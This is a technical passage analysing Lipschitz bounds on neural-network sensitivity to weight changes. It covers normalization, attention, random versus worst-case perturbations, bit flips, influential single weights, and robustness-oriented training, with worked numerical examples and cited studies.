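The proof turns this into a result about weights by using the identity matrix as the input batch, so that the first layer's output before normalization is its weight matrix, W₁. Two exponentially close versions of W₁ can therefore produce the two activation matrices, with all later weights the same in both networks. This exponentially small weight change moves the output by a fixed amount, which makes L_θ exponentially large. Soleymani and colleagues extend the construction to batch normalization that also subtracts the mean, and to ReLU networks. For ReLU networks,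 they add a shift that keeps every activation positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.

### What the theorem means for a trained network

The theorem shows that norm limits on individual layers can't rule out extreme sensitivity, because some weights within those limits produce it. It doesn't show that training produces such weights. Soleymani and colleagues chose every rotation in the proof to increase the separation between two inputs, and in their experiments they searched for the best rotation layer by layer. With those rotations, specially constructed pairs of inputs moved apart exponentially with depth, but the median and 95th-percentile amplification among randomly chosen nearby pairs stayed almost flat.

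They also tested trained networks, but by adding noise to images rather than weights. In a ResNet56 trained on small photographs, noise that introduced new directions into an image's matrix of pixels did much more damage than equally strong noise that kept the original directions. This fits the proposed mechanism but doesn't measure L_θ for any trained network.

In deployment, batch normalization usually divides by fixed averages recorded during training instead of statistics from the current batch. Each neuron's values are then multiplied by a constant, which can be merged into the weights. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because its proof relies on divisors that adapt to the activations. In the two-neuron example, fixed divisors of 1.37 and 0.37 would still double a small angle at each layer, but the merged weight matrix has spectral norm 2.7, so the layer norms now reflect this sensitivity.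 For a deployed network with fixed statistics, the norm-based bounds are valid again as long as they use the merged weights.

Transformers mostly use *layer normalization* or the closely related RMS normalization, which rescale each token's activations separately. Soleymani and colleagues' proofs don't apply to these either. The rotations in their construction would be harmless here because they preserve a vector's length, so there is no change in length for normalization to correct.

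Weights that shrink some directions can still make a perturbation grow exponentially. Suppose each layer keeps the first entry of a vector, halves the second and then divides the vector by its length. The vector (0, 1) becomes (0, 0.5), and normalization restores it to (0, 1). If a weight change in the first layer adds 0.001 to the first entry, the later weight matrices leave that entry unchanged and normalization doubles it each time. Every weight matrix again has spectral norm 1. Real transformers also have skip connections, so this example is only a reason not to rely too heavily on the norms.

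### Attention has no global constant

Self-attention lets each token collect information from the others. Three weight matrices turn each token's vector into a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one's query with the other's key, usually divided by the square root of the number of entries in the query. Softmax turns a token's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the token's output is the weighted average of the values.

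Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that this function has no global input Lipschitz constant. In their one-dimensional argument, every token is a single number and all the weights are 1, so the score between tokens xᵢ and xⱼ is xᵢ · xⱼ. If xᵢ is zero, all its scores are zero and its output is the plain average of the tokens. Moving xᵢ slightly away from zero shifts its attention toward one end of the tokens' range, and the output changes at a rate equal to the variance of the tokens plus a small direct contribution from xᵢ.

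With tokens 0, 10 and −10, that rate is 67. Raising the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to about 5.8. With tokens 0, 100 and −100, the rate is about 6,667. The rate grows with the square of the token size, so no single constant can bound it for all inputs, even though all the weights are 1. Kim and colleagues prove the same for vectors of any dimension, provided none of the weight matrices is zero. They also show that attention based on the distance between queries and keys does have a global constant if queries and keys share the same weights.

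### What bounded inputs restore

Ordinary attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if the size of the tokens is bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this makes the lack of a global constant unimportant in practice, because a transformer has only finitely many possible inputs. The inputs are indeed bounded, but this alone doesn't show how large the constant is. To bound the effect of weight changes, the size limit must also hold for the perturbed activations.

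Layer normalization supplies such a bound automatically. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, notes that the typical size of a normalized token's entries is limited by the layer's own scale and shift parameters, however large the token was before. If B is this limit, measured as a root mean square, the Lipschitz constant of an attention layer is at most

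**‖W_O‖₂ · Σ (‖W_V‖₂ + (2dB²/√d_h) · ‖W_Q‖₂ · ‖W_K‖₂ · ‖W_V‖₂)**

The sum runs over the layer's attention heads, which work in parallel. W_Q, W_K and W_V are a head's query, key and value matrices, and W_O combines the heads' outputs. Each token's vector has d entries, and each query has d_h. The first term in the brackets comes from changes in the values, and the second from changes in how much attention each token receives.

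The second term is usually much larger. With d = 768, d_h = 64, B = 1 and every norm equal to 1, the second term is 192 and the first is 1. Multiplying the norms together, as if this were an ordinary ReLU layer, would give 1 per head.

Emadi also gives a sharper local version, in which the second term is multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is near 1 if the tokens can be split into two groups that each get about half of the attention, and near 0 if one token gets nearly all of it. In three language models with 774 million parameters, attention became much more concentrated during early training, with the largest weight in a row rising from 0.01 to 0.17 on average. But at least half of the sampled rows in every layer still had a factor close to 1, so concentration did little to reduce their bound.

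These constants measure the change in the worst-affected token. Measuring the combined change across all tokens gives a different constant. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) show in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that, on a bounded set of inputs, this constant grows at most in proportion to √n for a text of n tokens, and that this rate is accurate for reasonable lengths.

Normalization has its own Lipschitz constant, which Emadi bounds by the largest scale parameter divided by √ε, where ε is the small number added to the variance before dividing. With a scale of 1 and ε = 0.00001, the bound is about 316, and it multiplies the attention constant in a bound for the whole layer. Normalization is only that sensitive for tokens whose entries are nearly equal, so the combined bound is finite but usually far too high.

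*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) avoids some of this by dividing the attention scores by the number of entries in the query instead of the square root of that number. The paper proves that attention then has a Lipschitz constant of 1 if the queries, keys and values have unit norm.

### Changing the query and key weights

The results so far in this part concern changes to the tokens. For weight changes, consider two tokens, R and −R, with key and value weights of 1 and a query weight of w. The output for the first token is

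R · tanh(R²w)

where tanh is a smooth curve that has slope 1 at zero and levels off at −1 and 1. At w = 0 the output changes at a rate of R³. Tokens ten times as large therefore make attention a thousand times as sensitive to the query weight, because the token size enters once through the query, once through the keys and once through the values.

*Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (2021) gives a general bound for tokens of length at most 1. It leaves out the division of the scores and the final matrix W_O. Changing all three of a head's matrices moves each token's output by at most

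**2 · ‖W_V‖₂ · ‖Δ(W_Q W_Kᵀ)‖₂ + ‖ΔW_V‖₂**

where Δ stands for the change in whatever follows it. For tokens of length up to R, the first term grows by a factor of R³ and the second by a factor of R. This matters because normalized tokens are not short. A token with 768 entries of typical size 1 has length about 28, and its cube is about 21,000.

The query and key matrices appear in this bound only as a product, so it avoids the problem from the beginning of the section. Multiplying W_Q by 100 and dividing W_K by 100 changes neither the function nor the bound. The effect of a fixed change in one matrix still depends on the other. If only W_Q changes, the first term is at most 2 · ‖W_V‖₂ · ‖ΔW_Q‖₂ · ‖W_K‖₂, so large key weights make the query weights more sensitive. *On Generalisation Error Bounds for Transformers* (2024) also treats the product as a single matrix and follows a change in it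 through the scores and the softmax to the output.

The tanh formula also shows that large changes to the query and key weights have a limited effect, because the output stays between −R and R however large w becomes. In general, a head's output is an average of the values, so changing the query and key weights can't move it by more than the greatest distance between two values. A hardware fault that makes a value weight enormous can make the head's output enormous too. The same fault in a query weight can direct all the attention to the wrong token, but it can't make the output enormous unless the arithmetic overflows. A bound proportional to the size of the weight change doesn't distinguish between these two faults.

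The same dependence on query and key weights has appeared in transformer training. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), which describes a model for tabular data, reports that growth in these weights preceded sudden jumps in the gradient and the loss. Normalizing the queries and keys stabilized training. It stops the size of the weights from directly setting the size of the scores. But as with batch normalization, a matrix that feeds into a normalization step becomes more sensitive to a change of fixed size as its weights get smaller.

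*Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) bounds the expected change in attention logits at each training step by adjusting the learning rates of the query and key weights based on the weights' current values. In short runs on one dataset and one architecture, training was about as stable as with normalized queries and keys.

Smaller attention scores may also make a model more tolerant of rounding. *DriveZero* (2026) trained a driving model and shrank its query and key weights whenever a score exceeded 1,000. The model's outputs in 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic differed by 0.004 on average, less than for versions trained with normalized queries and keys or with no control on the scores. The lower precision rounded the activations as well as the weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rounding the weights.

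## Worst-case and typical weight changes

Even an exact L_θ measures the output's sensitivity only in the most sensitive direction in weight space, and rounding errors and random noise almost never point in that direction. A weight change that ruins a network can therefore have the same norm as one that barely affects it, or a much smaller norm. A bound of the form L_θ · ‖δ‖ doesn't capture this difference because it depends on the size of the change but not its direction.

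### How far noise is from the worst direction

Suppose a model has a million weights, and its output is 100 times the first weight and does not depend on the others. Its parameter Lipschitz constant is 100, so the bound on the output change is 100 for any weight change of norm 1. A change of norm 1 that goes entirely into the first weight moves the output by 100. Random noise of norm 1 spreads over all the weights, so it moves the first weight by about 0.001 and the output by about 0.1.

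Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, prove a general version of this for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ added independently to every weight. To first order, the resulting change in the loss has standard deviation σ times the length of the gradient, regardless of the number of weights, d. The norm of the noise, however, grows with d and is about σ√d. A change of the same norm in the worst direction, along the gradient, would move the loss by σ√d times the gradient's length, which is √d times the typical effect of the noise. For a model with seven billion weights, √d is about 84,000.

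Trying many random directions barely narrows the gap. The largest effect among N random draws grows only as √(2 ln N), so the best of a million draws has about five times the effect of a typical one. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko considered random changes that improve a model, but the calculation is the same for changes that damage it.

In the ResNet18 that Evans and Tanner pruned, a weight change with norm below 0.1 overcame the image's margin of 2.55. A ResNet18 has roughly 11 million weights, so by the first-order calculation, random noise would need a norm of at least about 11 to typically move the margin that much. The network is unlikely to stay linear that far, so the calculation doesn't predict when noise would flip the answer. But it suggests that the weight change from pruning is much closer to the sensitive direction than random noise is.

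Rounding to the nearest grid point should behave more like noise. Each weight's error depends on where the weight falls between two grid points, which usually has little to do with the gradient. The match isn't perfect, since 4-bit rounding can consistently lower a model's confidence, as described earlier.

The first-order calculation also stops working as the noise grows. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko place the roughly linear range around σ = 0.0001 for a Qwen model with half a billion weights. Beyond that range, the curvature of the loss matters. To second order, noise raises the average loss by σ²/2 times the sum of the curvatures along all the weights, which can grow with model size. So random noise eventually causes damage, though a change of the same norm along the most curved direction causes more.

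### Similar norms, different damage

*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reports the norms of several weight changes to one language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and their effects on the model. Most of the changes came from *unlearning* methods, which try to remove particular knowledge from a model, in this case knowledge about cyberattacks. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects.

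| Weight change | Norm | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 78.8% |
| Unlearning by further training | 26 | 78.2% |
| Random noise | about 404 | 74.0% |
| Pruning individual weights | 443 | 66.8% |
| Pruning by neuron | 464 | 76.4% |

The largest weight change lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, while a slightly smaller one lowered it by 12. The method that caused the larger drop removed the weights that mattered most for the unwanted knowledge, and this version of it did not penalize removing weights that also mattered for other subjects.

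The random noise also lowered the score by almost five points, even though its norm of 404, spread over nearly 15 billion weights, is about 0.003 per weight.

### Three kinds of direction in language models

In *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of random and worst-case directions. A later version of the paper appeared in 2026 as *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. The researchers move a trained model's weights along a chosen direction and, at points along the way, test its basic abilities, mathematics, coding and safety.

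Along random directions, the scores stayed nearly constant up to some noise level and then collapsed. Chen and colleagues call the flat region a *basin*. For Qwen2.5-7B at σ = 0.01, they state with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the score nearly unchanged on AdvBench, a safety test made up of harmful requests that a model should refuse.

Testing 44 random directions without finding a harmful one is enough to conclude, with 99% confidence, that fewer than 10% of directions are harmful. If 10% were harmful, 44 random draws would miss all of them less than 1% of the time. But almost 10% of directions could still be harmful, and random sampling has practically no chance of finding the worst one.

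When Chen and colleagues searched for a damaging direction instead, the model collapsed at a norm where random noise had almost no effect. A search like this may not find the worst direction, so the worst case could be even more damaging.

The directions produced by fine-tuning fell between the two. Another result from Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko may explain why. If a random change is confined to r directions that include the gradient, its typical effect is 1/√r of the worst case, rather than 1/√d. With r = 100, that is a tenth of the worst case instead of 1/84,000. Altaf's measurements showed that fine-tuning updates, though not random, concentrate in relatively few directions. Training moves the weights in directions that change the model's behaviour, so we should expect these updates to have a much larger effect than noise.

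The flat region is wider for some abilities than for others. Chen and colleagues find that pre-training creates a wide basin for basic abilities, and that fine-tuning creates smaller basins inside it for skills such as mathematics, coding and safety. In one of their tables, coding scores fall to zero by a noise level of 0.006, while the AdvBench score still holds at a higher level. The paper describes the basin using noise levels of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 in different places, so the basin's width is best read as an order of magnitude.

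### Plateaus and cliffs

Part of the flatness comes from how the tests are scored. Chen and colleagues found that scores based on likelihood, the probability a model assigns to a text, change smoothly as noise increases, while task scores stay flat and then drop sharply.

A question with two possible answers shows how both can be true of the same model. Suppose that each step along some direction reduces the margin by 1:

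| Margin | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Score on the question | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The loss rises at every step, but the score stays at 1 until the margin changes sign. If many questions have similar margins, their scores drop at around the same noise level, so the average score falls sharply there.

Scores probably drop more sharply on tasks with long answers. A single wrong token can make a program of hundreds of tokens fail, so a small error rate per token is enough to bring a coding score close to zero.

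A plateau in a task score is therefore weak evidence about L_θ. The logits may be changing throughout the plateau, with margins large enough that the answers stay the same. A steady score may be enough for someone who needs only the final answers, but it doesn't show that the model's probabilities are stable.

### A Lipschitz constant from averaging

Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee that covers every direction, including the worst. Instead of the score of a single model, it concerns the average score of many noisy copies. Let S(θ) be any score between 0 and 1, and let S̄(θ) be its average when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every weight. Then

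**|S̄(θ + δ) − S̄(θ)| ≤ ‖δ‖ / (√(2π) · σ)**

The averaged score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(√(2π)σ), or about 0.4/σ. This bound doesn't depend on the network's layers, norms or activations. The original score doesn't have to be continuous, so the bound also covers accuracy, which has no Lipschitz constant before averaging.

The reason is that the two averages use almost the same models. The noisy copies of θ form a cloud around θ, and the noisy copies of θ + δ form an identical cloud shifted by δ. If the shift is small compared with σ, the clouds mostly overlap, and the overlapping part contributes equally to both averages. Only the part that doesn't overlap can make a difference. For Gaussian clouds, this part is a fraction

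2Φ(‖δ‖/(2σ)) − 1

of the whole, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Since the score is between 0 and 1, the averages can't differ by more than this fraction. Φ is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/√(2π), and this gives the bound.

The same technique is better known for inputs, where it is called *randomized smoothing*. A classifier that averages its decisions over many noisy copies of an image has a guarantee that small enough changes to the image won't change the result.

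### How much the averaged bound guarantees

At σ = 0.01, the Lipschitz constant is about 40. A score between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 1, so the bound adds no information for weight changes with a norm above about 0.025.

For a model with seven billion weights, the noise has a norm of about 0.01 × 84,000 = 840. The model keeps its AdvBench score under most random changes of norm 840, but the theorem covers the worst change only up to a norm of 0.025, about 33,000 times smaller. This gap grows with model size, because the norm of the noise grows with √d while the guaranteed distance depends only on σ.

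Chen and colleagues also prove a tighter version, which uses the averaged score of the original model:

**S̄(θ + δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(S̄(θ)) − ‖δ‖/σ)**

Φ⁻¹ converts the score into a number of standard deviations, the weight change subtracts ‖δ‖/σ from that number, and Φ converts the result back. The bound comes from the worst case consistent with the original average, in which a flat boundary separates weights that score 1 from weights that score 0, and δ points straight at the boundary.

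If the averaged score starts at 0.99 and σ is 0.01, the two theorems guarantee the following:

| Norm of weight change | Lowest score, first theorem | Lowest score, tighter theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| 0.025 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.004 |

The tighter theorem gives a much better bound for small weight changes, but its guarantee also nearly vanishes once the norm of the change exceeds a few multiples of σ. No formula that uses only the starting average and the norm of the change can improve on it, because a score with a flat boundary reaches the bound exactly.

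Chen and colleagues' figures show the same gap. They put the edge of the plateau for random noise at a norm of about 251 and the guaranteed radius at 0.01. The fine-tuned models they compare were between 0.07 and 359 away from their starting points, so even the smallest update was seven times the guaranteed radius, and the largest went beyond the plateau.

The theorem also applies to the score averaged over noisy weights, not to the score of any single model. A developer could make the guarantee cover a deployed system's expected score by adding fresh noise to the weights for every query, but most developers deploy one fixed set of weights. That model can perform much worse than the average of its noisy copies if its weights lie in a small region of poor performance.

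Chen and colleagues try to infer a single noisy model's score from the average, but this step requires a Lipschitz constant for the original score, which is unknown. The constant would also have to be small. At σ = 0.01, a standard inequality for Gaussian noise guarantees that a single draw stays within 0.1 of the average with 99% probability only if the constant is about 3 or less. Accuracy has no finite Lipschitz constant, so this step can't be applied to it.

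### Bounding the probability of a failure

Replacing a worst-case bound on faults with a probabilistic one goes back at least to El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*. They were interested in *neuromorphic* chips, in which each neuron is a physical component that can fail. They rejected the product of spectral norms as too pessimistic and instead required only that the probability of faults raising the loss by ε or more be at most some small number.

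In their model, each neuron fails independently with a small probability p and then outputs zero. They compare two ways of computing the same output. Suppose 1,000 neurons each output 1, and p is 0.001. One network averages all of them, while the other uses only the first. Both networks output 1 when no neuron fails, and failures lower both outputs by 0.001 on average. But in the first network, the drop has a standard deviation of only about 0.001. In the second, the output has a one in a thousand chance of dropping to 0 and otherwise stays at 1.

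The two networks also have the same L_θ, √1,000 ≈ 32, because each multiplies 1,000 activations of 1 by a set of weights. But a single fault changes the weights by 0.001 in the first network and by 1 in the second.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues extend this to deeper networks by estimating the effect of each failure from the derivative of the output. The average error is approximately p times the sum of these derivatives, and the variance of the error is p times the sum of their squares. If the computation is spread across many neurons, each derivative is small and the variance shrinks as the layer gets wider. The theorem assumes that the network is smooth and that neighbouring neurons compute similar things. ReLU networks are not smooth, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that the approximation can fail for them. Language models appear to violate the second assumption, since some of their weights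 matter far more than others.

### One flipped bit compared with rounding

When a model stores its weights as 8-bit integers, flipping the top bit of one weight moves it by 128 grid steps, while rounding moves a weight by at most half a step. Rounding a whole matrix can still be the larger change in Frobenius norm. If the rounding errors in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix are independent and spread evenly between −½ and ½ step, their norm is about 1,180 steps, about nine times that of the flip.

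The order reverses in the spectral norm. The rounding errors have a norm of about 37 steps, because they are spread across many directions, while the flip has a norm of 128 steps, because the whole change is in one entry.

Whether rounding or the flip is worse depends on the input, so neither norm is enough to determine it. Rounding moves the layer's output by about 18 times the length of the incoming activation vector. The flip moves it by 128 times the one activation that the changed weight multiplies. If all 4,096 activations have the same size, the flip moves the output by only twice the length of the vector, about a ninth as much as rounding. If a single activation accounts for nearly all of the vector's length, a flip in a weight that multiplies it moves the output seven times as much as rounding.

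### Rare failures under random flips

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, found this kind of concentration in OPT-125M, a small language model. In each of 500 trials, they flipped each bit of the model's 8-bit weights with a probability of 0.0003. The affected matrices contain about 85 million weights, so each trial flipped roughly 200,000 bits. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials, but it exceeded 100 in 26 trials and reached 6,442 in the worst.

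With so many random flips, the norm of the total weight change should be almost the same in every trial, so it can't explain why 26 trials failed and the others didn't. Liu and Chen examined some of the failures and found single flips that could reproduce the collapse. In the cases they traced, the damaged weight multiplied an activation of about 6, while the surrounding activations were mostly below 0.2 in size.

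If each failure had come from a single such bit, a 5.2% failure rate would mean that about 180 of the roughly 680 million bits were individually catastrophic, or one in four million. We could learn almost nothing about them from the average effect of a random flip.

These failures are consistent with the Lipschitz bound, because the total weight change was so large that a realistic bound would have allowed a collapse in all 500 trials, including those where little happened. A single flip causes a much smaller total change, but it can still change a weight by about as much as the largest weight in its group, and the large activation raises L_θ.

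### Single flips in larger models

Larger models are vulnerable to single bit flips too. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) tested models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and found that one deliberately chosen flip could reduce accuracy to about zero. For example, the MMLU accuracy of Qwen3-14B in 16-bit format fell from 77% to 0%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the model had presumably stopped giving usable answers.

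The changed weight also stayed within the normal range for its layer, whereas the exponent flips described earlier make a weight enormous.

An in-range change isn't necessarily small, though. If the weights in a layer run from −1 to 1, turning 0.5 into −0.5 stays within the range but changes the weight by 1. The safe size for Evans and Tanner's ResNet18 image was 0.0032. The two networks are too different for that number to carry over, but the bound gives no reason to think a change of 1 is safe, so here too it held but was uninformative.

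Most single flips are much less harmful, even among bits that researchers expect to matter. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) used five methods to select 64 bits each in three models, then flipped the bits one at a time. Depending on the method, between 0 and 61 of the 64 flips raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from about 8 to above 1,000. For Gemma-2-2B, the number that raised perplexity above 1,000 was never more than 3. Across all 960 tests, 130 flips did so.

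Wang and colleagues suggest that differences in unusually large activations may partly explain why the models differ, but they haven't tested this. In their setup, a flip could change a weight by at most about the size of the largest weight in its matrix. So some of these changes were also large enough that a proportional bound would give only a weak guarantee, whether or not they did any damage.

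The same study shows that a model's behaviour can change even when its accuracy is stable. With one method, at least 14 of the 64 flips in Llama-2-7B reduced its accuracy on multiple-choice questions by less than a tenth, but made the model give the same answer to more than half of the questions.

### Single influential weights

Some models depend heavily on a handful of weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that setting two such weights in OLMo-1B to zero, at positions identified by earlier research, raised the model's perplexity from 13 to 47,951. That is about as bad as guessing uniformly from its vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens. Removing one to six weights also made four other models collapse.

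We can use the two-step argument in reverse to find how large L_θ must be to allow this collapse. The average loss rose by ln(47,951/13.09) ≈ 8.2. Cross-entropy is √2-Lipschitz, so the logits must have moved by at least 5.8 on average. The largest weights in OLMo-1B are about 0.83, so zeroing two weights is a change of norm at most 1.17. An average L_θ of about 5 is therefore enough to allow the collapse. This is small compared with the estimate of 564 for the ResNet18, so the bound wasn't violated, and even a very good upper bound on L_θ would probably not have ruled out the collapse.

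By contrast, moving each of the model's 1.28 billion weights by 0.0001 would produce a change of norm 3.6, three times as large. If the signs were random, this change would probably have little effect on the loss.

The size of the removed weights doesn't predict which removals do harm either. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights in each of five other models and saw no measurable effect. The largest weights in one of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, are about 1.2, well above those in OLMo-1B, yet its perplexity stayed at 12.21. They chose these weights by size rather than by their effect on activations, so the five models may still have influential weights.

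The choice of score also matters here, but in the opposite way from the plateaus under random noise. Zeroing two weights in OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.6 to 42,024, while its accuracy on four-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Subramanian and colleagues point out that a model can still rank four fixed answers fairly well after losing most of its ability to generate text.

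## Does the bound explain why a network is robust?

A Lipschitz bound guarantees that a small enough weight change does limited harm, but it may not explain why the harm is small. A speed limiter set to 200 km/h guarantees that a car stays below 200, but it doesn't explain why the car is doing 50. To count as an explanation, the bound should meet at least one of three conditions: it is close to the measured change, it ranks networks correctly by robustness even when its values are too high, or training networks specifically to lower it makes them more robust.

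In most measurements so far, the bound has not been close to the actual change. It followed the measured changes fairly well in Evans and Tanner's linear network, but their pruned ResNet18 withstood a weight change about 23 times the size the bound guarantees is safe. The remaining tests concern ranking and training.

### Shrinking the last layer

Dividing the last layer's weights by ten can lower a Lipschitz constant without making the network more robust. In the toy network, the logits at x = (1, 1) go from (4, 0, 0) to (0.4, 0, 0). All logits shrink by the same factor on every input, so no prediction changes.

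| | Original | Last layer divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 4 | 0.4 |
| Limit on loss change per unit of first-layer change | 2.83 | 0.28 |
| Safe change to the first layer | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Safe change to the last layer | 0.71 | 0.07 |

For changes to the first layer, L_θ falls from 2 to 0.2, because W₂ now stretches vectors by a tenth as much. This makes the limit on the loss change ten times smaller, but the predictions are no more robust. Every perturbed output is a tenth of what it was, so the same first-layer changes flip the prediction. The margin has also shrunk by a factor of ten, which leaves the safe size, margin/(√2 · L_θ), unchanged.

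For changes to the last layer, L_θ is the length of the incoming activations, which is still 4. The margin is ten times smaller, so the safe size is too. Moving two weights by 0.05 each now produces a tie, whereas before they had to move by 0.5 each. The elementwise limit from Tsai and colleagues behaves the same way, because its term for the last layer depends on the incoming activations and not on that layer's weights.

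The smaller safe perturbation size matters for noise or faults of a fixed size, but not for rounding to a grid scaled to the layer's largest weight.

Even the loss becomes steadier for only some weight changes. Zeroing the first hidden unit produces a tie in both networks, raising the loss by 1.06 in the original and by only 0.25 in the scaled one. But the scaled network is less confident, so its loss starts at 0.85 instead of 0.036, where the curve is steeper. For very small changes to the first layer, its loss is about 1.6 times as sensitive as the original's.

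Sampling from a language model at a temperature of 10 also divides all the logits by ten, which leaves the model's top choice unchanged but makes its sampled text close to random. So a smaller constant isn't evidence of robustness unless the margin stays the same or shrinks by a smaller factor.

### Do Lipschitz constants rank networks correctly?

The best-known evidence that these constants measure a real property of networks does take the margin into account. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, on handwritten digits and small photographs, using the real labels in some runs and random labels in others. Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so the network can only memorise them. The Lipschitz constants, measured as the product of the layers' spectral norms, correlated directly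 with the networks' excess risk, which is roughly how much worse they did on new data than on their training data. The full bound, which adds a correction factor and divides by the margin, also correlated with excess risk.

However, this ranking concerns performance on new images with the weights fixed, so it doesn't test robustness to weight changes. It is also a correlation across tasks of different difficulty. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that training picks more complex functions for harder tasks. If so, difficulty could raise both the norms and the error without the norms causing the error.

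Later work found that the ranking fails when the size of the training set varies. Tsai and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which this bound grew rapidly as researchers added training data, and they found the same in their own digit classifiers. More data normally improves a network's performance on new examples, so the bound should have shrunk.

Tsai and colleagues found that, in networks trained with their method, the product of spectral norms and the test error both fell as the training set grew. They conclude that the bound is "non-vacuous" in this setting. But a bound on an error rate is informative only if it is below 100%, and a downward trend doesn't show that it is.

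### Training to lower the bound

Tsai and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether lowering the bound makes a network more robust. They added two penalties to the cross-entropy loss. The first, weighted by λ, is their bound on how much the gap between the network's outputs for the correct class and any other class can change when every weight changes by up to 0.01. The second, weighted by μ, takes the absolute values of the entries in each weight matrix and adds the largest row sum to the largest column sum, then totals this over all the matrices.

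They trained four-layer digit classifiers and then attacked the weights. The attack takes 200 small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss, and keeps every weight within a set distance of its original value.

| Largest change to any weight | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, training with the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 70.3% | 80.3% |
| 0.005 | 19.0% | 50.2% |
| 0.008 | 9.7% | 39.9% |
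| 0.01 | 9.7% | 39.8% |
| 0.02 | 8.9% | 39.6% |

The improvement is large, though the last three rows are odd. Allowing the attacker two and a half times as much change should do more damage, but accuracy hardly changes. The attack may have failed to find the most damaging changes to these networks, in which case their true worst-case accuracy is lower.

Besides changing the bound, training left the robust network's weights more tightly concentrated around zero. Smaller weights alone can't explain the improvement. These networks have no biases, so halving every weight would leave the predictions unchanged but halve the size of the weight change the network can safely take. Training must therefore have altered the pattern of the weights in some helpful way. Tsai and colleagues credit the improvement to larger margins and better generalization. Each penalty also helped on its own.

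Training didn't minimise the guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. That bound is cross-entropy plus the full limit on the gap, which corresponds to λ = 1, but the best digit classifier used λ = 0.0125. When Tsai and colleagues raised both coefficients too far, robustness fell again.

The same thing happened with a small convolutional network trained on photographs. Ordinary training gave 58.7% accuracy, which fell to 13.1% when the attack could change each weight by 0.001. With λ = 0.0005, accuracy was only 42.7% without the attack but stayed at 38.7% under it. Raising λ to 0.0006 lowered both numbers, to 38.2% and 30.2%, so past some point, penalizing the bound more heavily reduces accuracy without improving robustness.

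It's also unclear how much the exact form of the penalty matters. In a version of the digit experiment with 1,000 training images, Tsai and colleagues replaced the penalty on row and column sums with ordinary weight decay, which penalises squared weights. The best accuracy under attack was 74.7%, compared with 75.1% for their own penalty. This difference means little, because three runs without the penalty that should have been equivalent scored 68%, 38% and 66%.

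They also compared their method with training directly on attacked weights, which gave 10% to 14% accuracy under every attack, including the weakest. That network had apparently failed to learn the task, so the comparison is weak evidence for the value of the bound.

The most encouraging result comes from rounding the weights to 2 bits, a kind of change not used in training. Rounding lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 85 percentage points and the robust network's by 29. But the robust network's more concentrated weights may also have fewer outliers and so smaller rounding errors, in which case part of the gain comes from a smaller δ instead of a less sensitive network.

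### A safe radius from curvature

Some recent claims about language-model safety rest on a related bound. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) proposes ShaPO, a method that trains a model to prefer safe responses even after small harmful changes to its weights. Every fifth training step, ShaPO finds a small weight change that raises the loss as steeply as possible, then updates the model to reduce the loss at the changed weights. It perturbs only about 1% of the neurons, chosen because they align with a direction that separates safe from unsafe responses.

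The paper derives a safe radius from the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes. Suppose the loss is ℓ, its slope is zero and its largest curvature in any direction is κ. A weight change of size r then raises the loss by at most about ½κr². If the model counts as safe while its loss is below some threshold τ, the safe radius is

**r = √(2(τ − ℓ)/κ)**

On LLaMA-3-8B, Yang and colleagues measured a largest curvature of 25.2 before safety training and 15.0 after direct preference optimisation (DPO). It was 9.5 after Dr.DPO, a variant designed for unreliable preference data, and 6.2 after ShaPO. At equal loss, reducing the curvature from 25.2 to 6.2 doubles the radius, while reducing it from 9.5 to 6.2 increases the radius by 23%.

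Yang and colleagues measure the curvatures and the falling rates of unsafe answers across the same four models. They infer the larger radius, but don't test it by perturbing the trained models' weights until the models become unsafe.

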